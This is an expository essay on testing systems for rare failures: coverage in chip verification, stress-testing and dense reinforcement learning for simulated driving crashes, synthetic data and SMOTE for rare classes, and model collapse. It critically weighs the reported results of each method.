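Intel used functional coverage widely on Banias, a laptop processor. Engineers listed 1.3 million conditions for the tests to cover, and coverage work took 12% of the verification effort. Gluska's *Coverage-Oriented Verification of Banias* reports that they found 360 bugs in the last six months before the design went to manufacture. Only 19 of these came from investigating conditions that the tests had missed, and 17 of the 19 were in a single unit.

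By contrast, 160 bugs were in functions missing from the coverage list, mostly because the team had put off testing them. Another 37 were in functions on the list, but in specific cases that its authors had overlooked. Engineers found 36 more after improving the checkers or the test setup.

The figure of 19 somewhat understates the value of coverage. Gluska judges that these bugs were more severe than almost all the others from that period, and that at least ten would probably have escaped otherwise. The unit with 17 of the bugs was the most complex one, and because time was short, its engineers had cut their list down to the risky features. In other units, the lists were often too detailed and covered functions that random tests had already exercised thoroughly. Empty bins therefore led to bugs almost only where engineers had good reason to expect them.

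CovR reports a more controlled test, in which Abdelatty and colleagues connected their model to two existing systems that generate complete test setups, including the checker. They planted ten small faults in each design and counted the setups that caught all ten. Averaged over four comparisons, coverage rose by 18.95 percentage points, but the share of setups that caught every fault rose by only 1.19 points. In one comparison, that share fell from 1.2% to zero.

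Catching all ten faults is a strict standard, so the result may miss improvements from, say, five faults to eight. The checkers were also poor, since even before the change at most 52% of the setups accepted a fault-free design. Vedantam had a similar problem in hand-written test code, which read data on the wrong clock for more than 50 days before a separate monitor exposed the mistake.

Csmith's randomly generated programs exposed hundreds of bugs in two major compilers, GCC and LLVM, but adding 10,000 of them to the compilers' existing tests raised the share of code lines covered by less than one percentage point. The existing tests must have run most of the faulty code, but not with the combination of conditions that makes it fail.

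Coverage is useful for finding untested parts of a system, but it is weak evidence that one generator finds more bugs than another. To compare generators, a team can plant faults and count how many each generator exposes with the same checker. However, planted faults are usually small, isolated changes, so these counts may be a poor guide to how well a generator finds failures that need several rare conditions at once.

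## Experiments on finding rare crashes in simulated driving

Companies that test driving software have borrowed constraints, random draws and coverage from chip design. These methods are harder to apply to driving because a dangerous scene takes several seconds to develop and the car under test affects how it turns out. A generator can feed any two numbers to an arithmetic circuit, but if the car brakes as soon as a lorry starts to move over, the generator can't guarantee that the lorry will end up three metres ahead of the car.

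### Describing a family of road scenes

A *scenario language* lets engineers describe thousands of related scenes in a few lines. In Scenic, which Daniel Fremont and colleagues presented in 2019, engineers write positions, speeds and weather as probability distributions and add constraints with the word "require". Scenic first rules out parts of the map where no scene could satisfy the constraints, then draws scenes at random and discards any that break one.

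OpenSCENARIO DSL, a standard from the automotive organisation ASAM, is more closely related to the chip languages. Hollander, who developed e, co-founded Foretellix, which contributed its own scenario language to the standard. Constraints begin with the word "keep" in both e and OpenSCENARIO DSL, and engineers can define coverage alongside the scenario.

A simple scenario might have another car cut in ahead of the car under test. Engineers could describe it with three values:

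| Value | Allowed range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when the other car enters the lane | 5 to 50 metres | 5–10, 10–20, 20–50 |
| How much slower the other car is | 0 to 10 metres per second | 0–3, 3–6, 6–10 |
| Road surface | dry, wet, standing water | one for each |

One constraint might require the other car to come from a lane going in the same direction. Combining the ranges for gap, approach speed and water on the road gives 27 bins. If the generator draws every value uniformly, the bin with the shortest gap, the fastest approach and standing water comes up about once in 68 draws.

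However, the generator controls only the other car. If the car under test detects the other car drifting over and slows down, the gap will be longer than planned and the bin for short gaps will stay empty. Engineers therefore have to measure coverage from what happened in the run, not from what the generator specified. An empty bin may mean that the tests were poor or that the car drives well enough to stay out of that situation.

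Lists of bins also become impractical when many vehicles interact. If eight vehicles each choose among 33 actions every tenth of a second, there are about 1.4 trillion possible combinations at every step. For traffic like this, researchers mostly use programs that search for failures.

### Searching for the most probable failure

Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues presented *adaptive stress testing* in 2015 and used it on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that alerts pilots to approaching aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. At each time step of a simulation, a search program selects a disturbance that would otherwise be random, such as an unexpected change in how one of the aircraft flies. The program searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure.

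If *s*ₜ is the state of the simulation at step *t* and *x*ₜ is the disturbance, the program looks for the sequence that maximises

*p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *s*₂) × … × *p*(*x*_T | *s*_T), provided that the run ends in a failure.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the program can receive ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) as a reward at each step. A run that ends without a failure gets a large penalty. The penalty can be smaller if the aircraft came close to each other, which helps guide the search before it has found any failure.

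For disturbances that follow a bell curve, one that is *z* standard deviations from the average has a penalty of *z*²/2. A single error of 5 standard deviations therefore has a penalty of 12.5, while ten errors of 1.5 standard deviations each have a total penalty of 11.25. If both cause a collision, the search returns the ten moderate errors, which are about 3.5 times as likely.

For ACAS X, a failure meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search program needed to control only the simulator's random numbers, so it could test the software without knowing how it worked. Lee and colleagues also made a version that looks for encounters in which a new system fails and an older one doesn't, which helps engineers check whether an update has made anything worse.

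The most probable sequence doesn't always belong to the most common kind of failure. Suppose one kind can happen in only one way, with a probability of three in a billion, and another can happen in a thousand ways, each with a probability of one in a billion. The search returns the first kind, although the second is over 300 times as common. Adaptive stress testing also doesn't give a failure rate. Engineers need the weighted estimates from importance sampling to get one.

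### The curse of rarity

Programs that learn from failures have trouble starting to learn when failures are rare. Liu and Feng call this the *curse of rarity*. The events of interest are so rare, among so many variables, that most data contain very little information about them. Their theorem gives the resulting increase in the variance of the gradients (the training adjustments), and a simple example shows how large the increase can be.

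Suppose one example in a million is informative and moves a network's parameter by 1 in the right direction, while every other example moves it by about 1 in a random direction. In the average over *n* examples, the useful part is one millionth and the noise is about 1/√*n*, so the two are equal only when *n* reaches a trillion. If the training program sets the contributions of the uninformative examples to zero, the useful part stays the same, but the noise falls by a factor of a thousand. A million examples, of which on average one is informative, are then enough to make the two equal.

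Liu and Feng distinguish this from the difficulty of having many variables, which deep learning handles much better. Their example is the board game Go, which has about 10³⁶⁰ possible states. But every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so every game provides some information about how to play. Nearly every simulated drive ends without a crash, so a program rewarded only for crashes learns nothing from most drives.

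### Training traffic on the moments that matter

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied this idea to simulated traffic. They trained the vehicles around the car under test to make dangerous manoeuvres, but only on data from moments when a crash was possible. The method works as follows:

1. Simulate a drive and record the position and speed of every vehicle at each step.
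2. For each step, calculate a cautious upper estimate of the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second.
3. Remove the steps where a crash is not a realistic possibility.
4. Join the remaining steps, as if each dangerous moment followed directly after the last.
5. Pass the reward for the final outcome back along this shortened sequence and adjust the network.

In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the car to brake. A second vehicle changed lanes 2.8 seconds later and caused a collision. Step 4 removes the 28 uneventful time steps in between, so the training program can connect the crash with the first cut-in more directly.

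The researchers first tried the method on the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible on a three-lane highway. A network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car, and each crash earned a reward of 20. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, but the dense version learned to cause crashes with the same settings. It discarded 99.3% of the time steps, including every step of 80.5% of the runs. According to the theorem, using only the remaining 0.7% cuts the variance of the adjustments by a factor of about 140.

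The harder task was to estimate how often the car would crash in normal traffic. For this, the simulated vehicles behave normally nearly all the time, and the network sets the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments. Its reward for a run *x* is

*r*(*x*) = −*I*(*x*) × *W*(*x*) × *W*₀(*x*),

where *I* is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. *W* is the run's importance weight under the traffic in training, and *W*₀ is its weight under the traffic that collected the data. A crash that the trained traffic would produce too rarely has a large *W* and so a large penalty. Averaged over the training data, the reward equals minus the part of the estimate's variance that training can change, so a higher reward means that engineers need fewer tests.

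When Feng and colleagues collected data with the latest version of the trained traffic, crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. Using the same fixed traffic throughout avoided this problem. They also prove that the best traffic for collecting data does nearly the opposite of the traffic being trained, making a manoeuvre more often when the trained traffic makes it less often.

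Their results compare the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Tests in normal traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Copy of a German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
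| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic as in normal traffic, but the number of tests needed fell by a factor of only about 2,000. The crashes had unequal weights, so each one added less precision to the estimate.

The team checked the result by simulating 234 million tests in normal traffic, and the total crash rate agreed. The breakdown by type of crash also agreed within the precision of the comparison, but this check is limited because, at the reported rate, the tests contained only about 37 crashes, so some types can have occurred only a few times.

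In the track tests, a real Lincoln sedan running the open-source driving system Autoware drove on an empty road among virtual vehicles. A simulator tracked the car's position and moved the virtual traffic in response, while the car's software received data on the virtual vehicles as if they were real. The car could crash into them without damage. The highway tests took place at the American Center for Mobility, and the urban tests at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site.

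The ratios of more than 100,000 from the tracks are less reliable than those from the simulations. The figure of 25 million test runs used for comparison must have been calculated from the estimated crash rate, because nobody drove that many. With only 117 or 156 tests, a rare type of crash with a large weight could easily be missing, and the computed error would not reveal it. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* puts the reduction in test miles at 99.99%, but its headline gives a factor of a thousand, or 99.9%, which is closer to what the simulations support.

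Feng and colleagues call an estimate "unbiased" if it agrees on average with their simulation of normal traffic. It can still be wrong about real roads if the simulation is inaccurate. They varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road but left weather as a possible extension, so their tests could not reveal that a car drives into floods.

The method also depends on recognising dangerous moments well. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) counts a moment as critical if the average of several estimates gives any chance of a crash from there. It also starts the simulated drives at critical moments, so the program doesn't have to wait for one to arise. But if all the estimates miss a kind of danger, the program discards moments with that danger as harmless.

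### Adding near misses

Training the car requires different data from training the traffic around it. Liu and Feng warned in 2022 that crashes alone may not be enough, because the training calculation needs examples of both failure and success. If a car meets a hundred cut-ins and crashes every time, whether it brakes, swerves or carries on, the records can't show which response is better. But if it avoids half of the crashes by braking early, comparing the two halves shows that early braking is the better response.

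*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) similarly argues that crashes are too rare and random to train crash-prediction models that need a lot of data, and that near misses are a much richer source.

University of Michigan researchers reported an experiment with this approach in *Nature Communications* in 2026. According to Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated tests, and training on both improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at Mcity. Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, said the work addresses a "seesaw problem" in which developers train a system to handle one problem, and later another side of it or an entirely new problem appears.

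The 90% is hard to interpret because neither Michigan Engineering nor the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars*, a second announcement of the study, says how the researchers measured safety performance or what baseline they used. If they measured the crash rate, the vehicle crashed a tenth as often as the baseline, which could be the same vehicle before the extra training or one trained on crashes alone. Only a comparison with the second would show that near misses made the difference, and only if both vehicles had the same amount of training data. A photo caption in Michigan Engineering's account also says "up to 90%", which suggests that this was the best of several results.

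### Crashes that nobody could avoid or nobody would cause

Critics of these searches object that many of the crashes they find are useless. A program rewarded for every crash will cause crashes in the easiest way, which is often to leave the car no way out. In one crash that Feng and colleagues describe, one vehicle cut in from the right, another moved over from behind on the left, and a third accelerated from behind on the right, surrounding the car. Each manoeuvre is plausible, but real drivers would seldom make all three together.

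The simulated vehicles also completed each lane change in one second. People usually take several seconds, so a car on a real road would have more time to react. Adaptive stress testing has a similar problem. Anthony Corso and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2019 that it tends to find unavoidable failures and to find the same types repeatedly.

An estimate of the crash rate should include unavoidable crashes, as long as their weights reflect how often other road users really cause them. But these crashes waste the time of engineers looking for faults in the software, and they can make training worse.

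Adaptive stress testing penalises improbable behaviour to exclude far-fetched crashes. In the truck tests by Warner and colleagues, a search for likely and varied failures caused far fewer collisions than one trained only to cause collisions, which suggests that most collisions from an unrestricted search depend on unlikely errors. But the penalty is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. For example, a penalty that treats three drivers' manoeuvres as independent will make a crash like the one above look too improbable if the first manoeuvre tends to cause the other two.

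Likelihood also says nothing about whether the car could have avoided the crash. A stationary car that another driver hits from behind has had a perfectly ordinary accident, and there may be nothing to fix in its software. An *avoidability filter* removes such cases by asking whether a competent driver could have prevented the crash. For a cut-in, the calculation can be simple. If the car is closing on the other vehicle at speed *v*, starts braking after a delay τ and slows down at a rate *b*, it needs a gap of at least

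*v*τ + *v*²/(2*b*).

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses a rule of this form with a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the car needs 11.8 metres. In the cut-in scenario above, about 3% of uniform draws leave too little room. A search rewarded for crashes will concentrate on that 3%. The filter restricts the search to the other 97%, where a crash is more likely to reveal a fault in the software.

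The filter's assumptions can make it too strict or too lenient. If standing water halves the available braking, the car needs about 20 metres instead of 11.8, so a filter that assumes a dry road will count some crashes as software failures even though braking couldn't have prevented them.

The result also depends on when the calculation starts. Suppose a car is rounding a bend at 40 mph when deep water comes into view 20 metres ahead. By the same formula, the car needs about 33 metres to stop, so a filter that starts at that moment will discard the crash as unavoidable. But at 30 mph the car could have stopped just in time, and a careful driver might have taken the bend at that speed. An avoidability filter should therefore start well before the danger appears, or it will discard crashes caused by driving too fast for the distance visible ahead.

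A third approach is to make simulated traffic behave more like human drivers. Human drivers usually try to avoid a collision, whereas a simulated vehicle rewarded for crashing keeps going. Michigan Engineering (2023) describes NeuralNDE, a simulated driving environment based on a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor. The researchers chose the roundabout because drivers there must constantly negotiate with one another. The 2026 crash-rate method also takes this approach, giving simulated drivers human errors at frequencies that reproduce crash statistics.

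Unavoidable simulated crashes are most harmful when they are used in training. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) considers training in which a generator changes the paths of other vehicles to lower the car's expected score, while the car learns to raise it. An unconstrained generator makes the scenes so hard that no response is better than another. The car then gets no useful signal about how to avoid an accident and becomes overly cautious. The scenes also have to change as the car's ability to handle them changes.

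*Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) tries to prevent this by training the other vehicles to produce near misses. It limits their speed and steering to keep them realistic, scores how critical each near miss is, and trains the car and the other vehicles in turn so that the scenes get harder as the car improves.

The best evidence on whether realism helps training comes from *RCG* (2025), which used data from real crashes to guide two existing scenario generators. Cars trained on the new scenes completed their drives more often than cars trained on the original ones, with an average gain of 9.2% in the success rate. They crashed about as often, and the improvement came mainly from leaving the road less. In two of the examples, a car trained with an original generator overreacted to a dangerous vehicle and swerved into other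 traffic or off the road, while the car trained with the RCG version got through. The more realistic opponents therefore made the cars less likely to overreact.

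## Experiments on synthetic data for rare classes and groups

Driving simulators create rare events by changing how the traffic moves. Many other systems are *classifiers*, which have the simpler task of sorting an image or a table row into a class such as "flooded road" or "dry road". They learn a rare class poorly if they have few examples of it. Developers can make more examples by interpolating between known ones, rendering new ones in a simulator, or sampling from a generative model.

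### How each method makes a rare case

The best-known interpolation method is SMOTE, which Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues published in 2002. It takes a rare case *x*ᵢ, picks one of its five nearest neighbours in the same class, *x*ⱼ, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them:

*x*_new = *x*ᵢ + λ(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ), with λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Suppose the records contain a flood 20 centimetres deep on a 30 mph road and one 40 centimetres deep on a 50 mph road. If λ is 0.25, the new flood is 25 centimetres deep on a 35 mph road. SMOTE cannot produce a 60-centimetre flood from this pair, or a 40-centimetre flood on a 30 mph road. It also gives every new case the rare label, which is wrong if ordinary cases lie between the two rare ones.

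*Domain randomisation* varies the appearance of simulated scenes, often unrealistically. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector only on simulated images with random textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. If colours and textures change in every image, the detector has to rely on what stays the same, such as shape. But the random variation has to include what the real world looks like. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually start with a simulator that is already close to the real environment and calibrate it further.

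A generative model learns from real examples and produces new ones. For images, developers often use a *diffusion model*, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. A rare class has too few pictures to train such a model from scratch, so developers take one already trained on a large collection and adjust it with a few dozen pictures of the rare class. Generative driving simulators apply similar methods to whole drives.

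### Much of SMOTE's benefit comes from moving the threshold

Developers can also handle a rare class without creating any data. They can give each rare example more weight in training (*class weighting*), or they can lower the classifier's threshold, which is the probability above which it predicts the rare class, typically 50%.

Suppose 1% of cases belong to a rare class, and a developer copies them until they make up half of the training data. This multiplies the odds of the rare class by 99, so a well-trained classifier will estimate a probability of 84% for a case whose true probability is 5%. With a threshold of 50%, it will catch more rare cases than a classifier trained on the original data. But the latter would catch the same cases with a threshold of 1%, and its probabilities would still be right.

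Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, compared SMOTE with these alternatives on 110 tabular datasets, using six kinds of classifier. SMOTE beat doing nothing in 83.5% of comparisons when scored by *G-mean*, which combines the share of rare cases classified correctly with the same share for ordinary cases. It won only 34.3% of the time when scored by *PR-AUC*, which measures how well a classifier ranks rare cases above ordinary ones across all thresholds.

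The table shows each alternative's median difference from SMOTE for random forests, a strong method that averages many decision trees.

| Alternative | G-mean | PR-AUC | Error in the probabilities (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, default threshold | 0.046 lower | 0.006 higher | 0.003 lower |
| Class weights | 0.002 higher (not significant) | no difference | no difference |
| Original data, tuned threshold | 0.039 higher | 0.006 higher | 0.003 lower |

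The case for SMOTE is stronger with weaker classifiers. In a 2019 benchmark by Kovács, as described by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE improved average scores for all four classifiers tested, but the benchmark did not include class weights or a tuned threshold. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) included both on 45 tasks and used the *F1 score*, which combines the share of rare cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Tuning the threshold raised F1 by 0.059 on average, and adding SMOTE brought the gain to 0.076. The median gain was 0.026 either way, so SMOTE added little on a typical task. With threshold tuning and SMOTE together, a simple neural network gained 0.170 and logistic regression only 0.005.

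SMOTE can harm newer models. When Intharah and colleagues added it to TabPFN-3.5, a pre-trained model for tabular data, PR-AUC fell by a median of 0.032.

Published results make SMOTE and its variants look better than this. Of 69 studies that proposed a new method, 68 reported that it was the best overall. The exception was the only study with a preregistered protocol.

Many researchers also contaminate their tests by oversampling the whole dataset before setting aside test cases. Some synthetic training cases may then closely resemble the test cases they were generated from. Intharah and colleagues read 110 papers that applied oversampling to a practical problem and found this error in 46. More than 20 studies of premature birth had made the same error and reported near-perfect predictions, but their scores fell sharply when other researchers split the data before oversampling.

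### Generated images of rare classes

In *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks*, Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large diffusion model on about 50 real images of a rare class. In one experiment the class was a disease visible on chest X-rays, and in the other, cracks in magnetic tiles. They generated about 1,000 synthetic images of each class without removing bad ones, added different numbers of them to the classifiers' training data, and tested the classifiers on real images. All the classifiers used class weights, including the baseline trained without synthetic images.

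| Training data | Rare cases caught | F1 | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, real images only | 13% | 0.193 | 0.846 |
| X-rays, four synthetic images per real rare one | 74% | 0.686 | 0.677 |
| Tiles, real images only | 6% | 0.051 | 0.141 |
| Tiles, four synthetic images per real rare one | 42% | 0.296 | 0.313 |

The synthetic X-rays made the classifier worse at ranking, although Dushenev and colleagues present both results as improvements. The original classifier ranked the X-rays well but had a bad threshold. Its PR-AUC of 0.846 is possible only if some threshold gives an F1 of about 0.69 or more, so lowering the threshold could probably have matched the best result without any synthetic images.

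The tile result is more convincing because the ranking improved too. The classifier did best when all its examples of cracks were synthetic, with an F1 of 0.310 and a PR-AUC of 0.375. It was still a poor crack detector, and this result contradicts the paper's general conclusion that synthetic images work best alongside real ones.

Larger experiments also have mixed results. *Gen-n-Val* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested generated data for outlining objects in photographs, using a collection in which rare categories often have fewer than 10 images. Adding about 60,000 generated objects raised average precision on the rare categories by 5.1 points, and adding about 727,000 raised it by 7.6. The group checked the generated objects automatically before using them. In *TMI* (2026), which studied the same kind of task, an existing generator restricted to rare categories lowered precision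 on them from 41.4 to 34.5, while the paper's own method raised it to 49.1. *TMI* attributes the weak results of another generator to unreliable labels; a generated object is little use for training if its outline is in the wrong place.

*Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) tested synthetic oversampling on two systems that classify medical conditions from photographs of faces. The better system's accuracy rose from 89.2% to 90.2%. This gain was the same with and without class weights, but it varied by more than a percentage point between repeats. The weaker system improved from 68.8% to 74.3%. The researchers used the same real images to select the final version of each model and to test it, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

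Few experiments compare adding synthetic images with collecting more real ones. *ChimeraLoRA* (2026) comes close. It started with four real images per class and added 500 generated ones. Images from many existing generators made the classifier worse than training on the four real images alone, although ChimeraLoRA's own images improved it. To measure how many real images the synthetic ones can replace, a team could set some real images aside and add them back a few at a time until the classifier did as well as one trained with synthetic images. If twenty real images of cracks helped as much as a thousand generated ones, it might be better to photograph more cracks in the factory.

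### A generator can't learn what its records lack

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, analysed when synthetic training data can be expected to help. They distinguish between generators that learn only from the developer's existing records and generators that also use an outside source. The first kind cannot add new information about the cases the model will be used on.

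A million floods generated from three daytime recordings, for instance, reveal nothing about floods at night. In the language of information theory, if *W* is the truth about the world, *S* is the set of records and *S̃* is synthetic data made from *S* alone, then

*I*(*W*; *S*, *S̃*) = *I*(*W*; *S*),

where *I* measures how much the data reveal about *W*. Adding *S̃* to the records reveals nothing more.

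Synthetic data of this kind can still improve a classifier, because training rarely extracts all the information in the records. Adding cases between the known ones can smooth the boundary between classes and stop the classifier from memorising individual examples. But Kulynych and colleagues report that recent studies found at most modest gains over copying existing cases or using SMOTE.

Larger gains are plausible when the synthetic data draws on knowledge from outside the original dataset. A simulator includes what its programmers know about optics and geometry. If it also includes the rule that water collects at the lowest point, it can simulate a flood in an underpass that nobody has ever seen flooded. The diffusion model in the tile experiment was trained on many other pictures before it was trained on 50 cracked tiles, which may be why its synthetic cracks were useful. In a medical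 study by Ktena and colleagues, discussed by Kulynych and colleagues, the generator was trained on outside collections that included unlabelled images from the place where the classifier would be used. The classifier then performed more consistently across demographic groups and better at new hospitals.

An outside source can have gaps too. *Beyond Objects* (2025) compared generators of aircraft images. One produced realistic images of the Boeing 737-400 but showed it only on the ground, so a classifier trained on them might learn to associate that aircraft with tarmac.

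Developers therefore need real rare cases to find out whether synthetic ones have helped, but they often turned to synthetic data because they lacked real cases. Kulynych and colleagues point out that testing takes fewer cases than training, perhaps hundreds instead of thousands. With 100 real floods, a measured accuracy of 90% is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a large improvement or a serious mistake. Without any real floods, a team can't tell whether its synthetic floods made the classifier better or worse.

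### Synthetic patients and false precision

Medical researchers also use synthetic cases to estimate quantities such as the effect of a treatment. *Testing Synthetic Data Where It Matters Most*, a June 2026 article from SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data, describes work on a rare inherited blood disorder. A single centre often has only 50 to 100 patients, and the article reports that adding synthetic patients could substantially increase statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect.

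Kulynych and colleagues, whose work is part of the same project, explain that this is dangerous because standard formulas assume every patient is a new observation. Suppose researchers have 100 real patients and add 300 synthetic ones from a generator that matches the average and spread of those 100 perfectly. The usual 95% confidence interval becomes half as wide, but it now contains the true average only about 63% of the time. The interval is too narrow because the synthetic patients repeat whatever was unusual about the original 100. Some methods avoid the problem by using real outcomes to measure and correct the error in the synthetic ones, but they work only for certain kinds of estimate.

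### Testing a model on synthetic members of a small group

Despite this, synthetic data can sometimes measure a model's accuracy on a small group better than the few real test cases can. van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, presented a method called 3S Testing:

1. Train a generative model on all the real test data.
2. Ask it for many records from the small group, such as older Black people in a table of incomes.
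3. Run the model under test on those records and calculate its accuracy.

To check 3S Testing, the researchers held back a much larger set of real data and treated the accuracy measured on it as the truth. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, accuracy estimates were off by an average of 11.9 points with 3S Testing and 20.3 points with the real test data alone.

This doesn't contradict the information argument, because the generator uses information that the ordinary method doesn't use. If a group has ten test cases and the model's true accuracy is 80%, the accuracy measured on those ten has a standard error of nearly 13 points. The generator also learns from everyone outside the group. If income depends on education similarly for everybody, the generator can use that pattern to fill in the small group. This introduces some bias but greatly reduces random error.

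Synthetic data can mislead if the group differs from everyone else in a way that ten real cases can't reveal. For example, a model that fails on older patients because their symptoms are different could perform well on synthetic older patients with the symptoms of younger ones. Van Breugel and colleagues train several generators and use the disagreement between them to calculate a margin of error. This margin contained the true value more often than those of rival methods, but generators trained on the same records can all miss the same thing. They also warn that the method may fail when there are only a handful of real cases.

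The method can also predict how accurate a model will be in a different population. Van Breugel and colleagues trained cancer models on American patients and predicted their accuracy on British ones, using only summary information about some of the British patients' characteristics. The average error was 2.3 percentage points, compared with 25.8 when they assumed the models would be as accurate as they were on American patients. The prediction relies on the other characteristics having the same relationship to the known ones in both countries.

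### Generating backgrounds that defeat a detector

3S Testing estimates accuracy, but a generator can also search for failures. In *AUTHENTICATION*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) searched for failures in programs that detect vehicles in photographs. They cut a car out of a real picture and had a diffusion model paint new surroundings, such as fog, snow or a road at night. At each step, they calculated which change to the noise would increase the detector's error and moved the picture slightly in that direction. The car stayed the same, so any new mistake had to come from the background.

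About 6.6% of the generated images caused a failure. The detector missed the car, mistook it for something else (such as a truck), or reported objects that weren't there. Missed cars were common in low-contrast scenes with fog or rain. Autumn leaves also appeared in many failures, though an engineer might not have thought to list them as dangerous.

It is unknown whether these failures would happen on real roads. Zarei and colleagues found that the images that caused failures were about as similar to the original photograph as the images that didn't, and took this as evidence that the failure-causing images weren't highly unrealistic. But all the generated images could share the same flaws, and some contained unnatural objects or uneven road markings. The paper reports no test on real photographs of similar scenes. It also gives no failure rate for backgrounds painted without the adversarial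 search, so it doesn't show how much the search helped.

The team also asked GPT-4o to explain the failures from a map of where the detector had focused. Its explanations sounded plausible, but it suggested that the detector had probably misclassified the car in all but one of the real car images, when the detector had misclassified none. The explanations may give engineers ideas to test, but they do not establish why the detector failed.

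### Model collapse

A generator's output may end up in the next generator's training data. As *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts, Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained indiscriminately on generated content lose the rare events in the original data and behave much more narrowly. Researchers call this *model collapse*.

Chance alone can eliminate rare scenes when each generator is trained on the previous one's output. Suppose a dataset has 100 road scenes, one of which is a flood, and a generator reproduces the proportions perfectly. It draws 100 new scenes, which become the only training data for the next generator. The chance that none of them is a flood is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and once floods are gone, no later generator can produce them. The chance that floods are gone rises to about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten. A type of scene that makes up half the data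 is almost certain to remain after ten rounds. Real generators also make systematic errors, which add to the loss.

If 50 of the 100 scenes in each round are new real recordings, floods can drop out of one round and return in a later one. The chance that ten rounds of these recordings contain no flood is less than 1%.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argued that keeping the old data is enough to prevent model collapse. Test error keeps growing when each round's synthetic data replace the earlier data, but soon levels off when the new data are added to the old. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argued in response that mixing real and synthetic data does not generally solve the problem unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

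The two papers partly disagree about what counts as collapse. The first uses the term for errors that grow without limit, while the second also includes a model that stops improving at a worse level than it would have reached with real data. The same system can therefore collapse under the second definition but not the first, because its error can level off and still be too high. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data falls towards zero, but also constructed cases outside those assumptions where collapse happens arbitrarily fast. By October 2026, the research summarised in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) showed that the outcome depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains, and how the amount of training data changes.

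An average error that levels off is not very reassuring for rare scenarios, because a model that has completely lost a class making up 1% of cases can still be right about the other 99%.

Filtering out bad synthetic examples can worsen the loss of rare cases. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied organisations such as hospitals that can't pool their data, so each one filters synthetic examples by comparing them with its own records. A hospital that has never seen a rare disease will tend to reject realistic examples of it. The researchers prove that this kind of filtering speeds up model collapse, and propose a shared reference that several organisations can build without exchanging raw data.

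Counting the rare examples in each round may not reveal the problem either. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained image generators for six rounds on a mixture of real pictures of clothing and earlier output, some of which they had randomly altered. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, the rare class, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The alterations had turned other items into images that only just counted as bags and had made the typical bags less typical. A team that generated flood images this way could have as many labelled "flood" as before, but with more puddles and fewer flooded roads among them.

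## Tests of whether simulated rare events match real ones

A simulated flood is useful for testing a car only if the car would respond to a real flood in the same way. A simulation can be realistic in three ways, and its purpose determines which of them matter. Its images can look real. Its physics and traffic can behave as they would in the real world, so that water slows a car by the right amount and other drivers brake when someone cuts in. Its test results can also match those on the road, so that the car fails in the simulator exactly when it would fail in reality.

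A simulated scene can look realistic and still give the wrong test result. Suppose people can't tell a simulated flood from a photograph, but the car being tested relies mainly on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The simulator models water as a solid surface that returns every pulse, so the car detects something well above the mapped road and stops. On a real street, still water reflects most of the pulses away from the car, so the lidar detects almost nothing and the car drives in. A less realistic-looking simulation with accurate lidar signals would test this car better.

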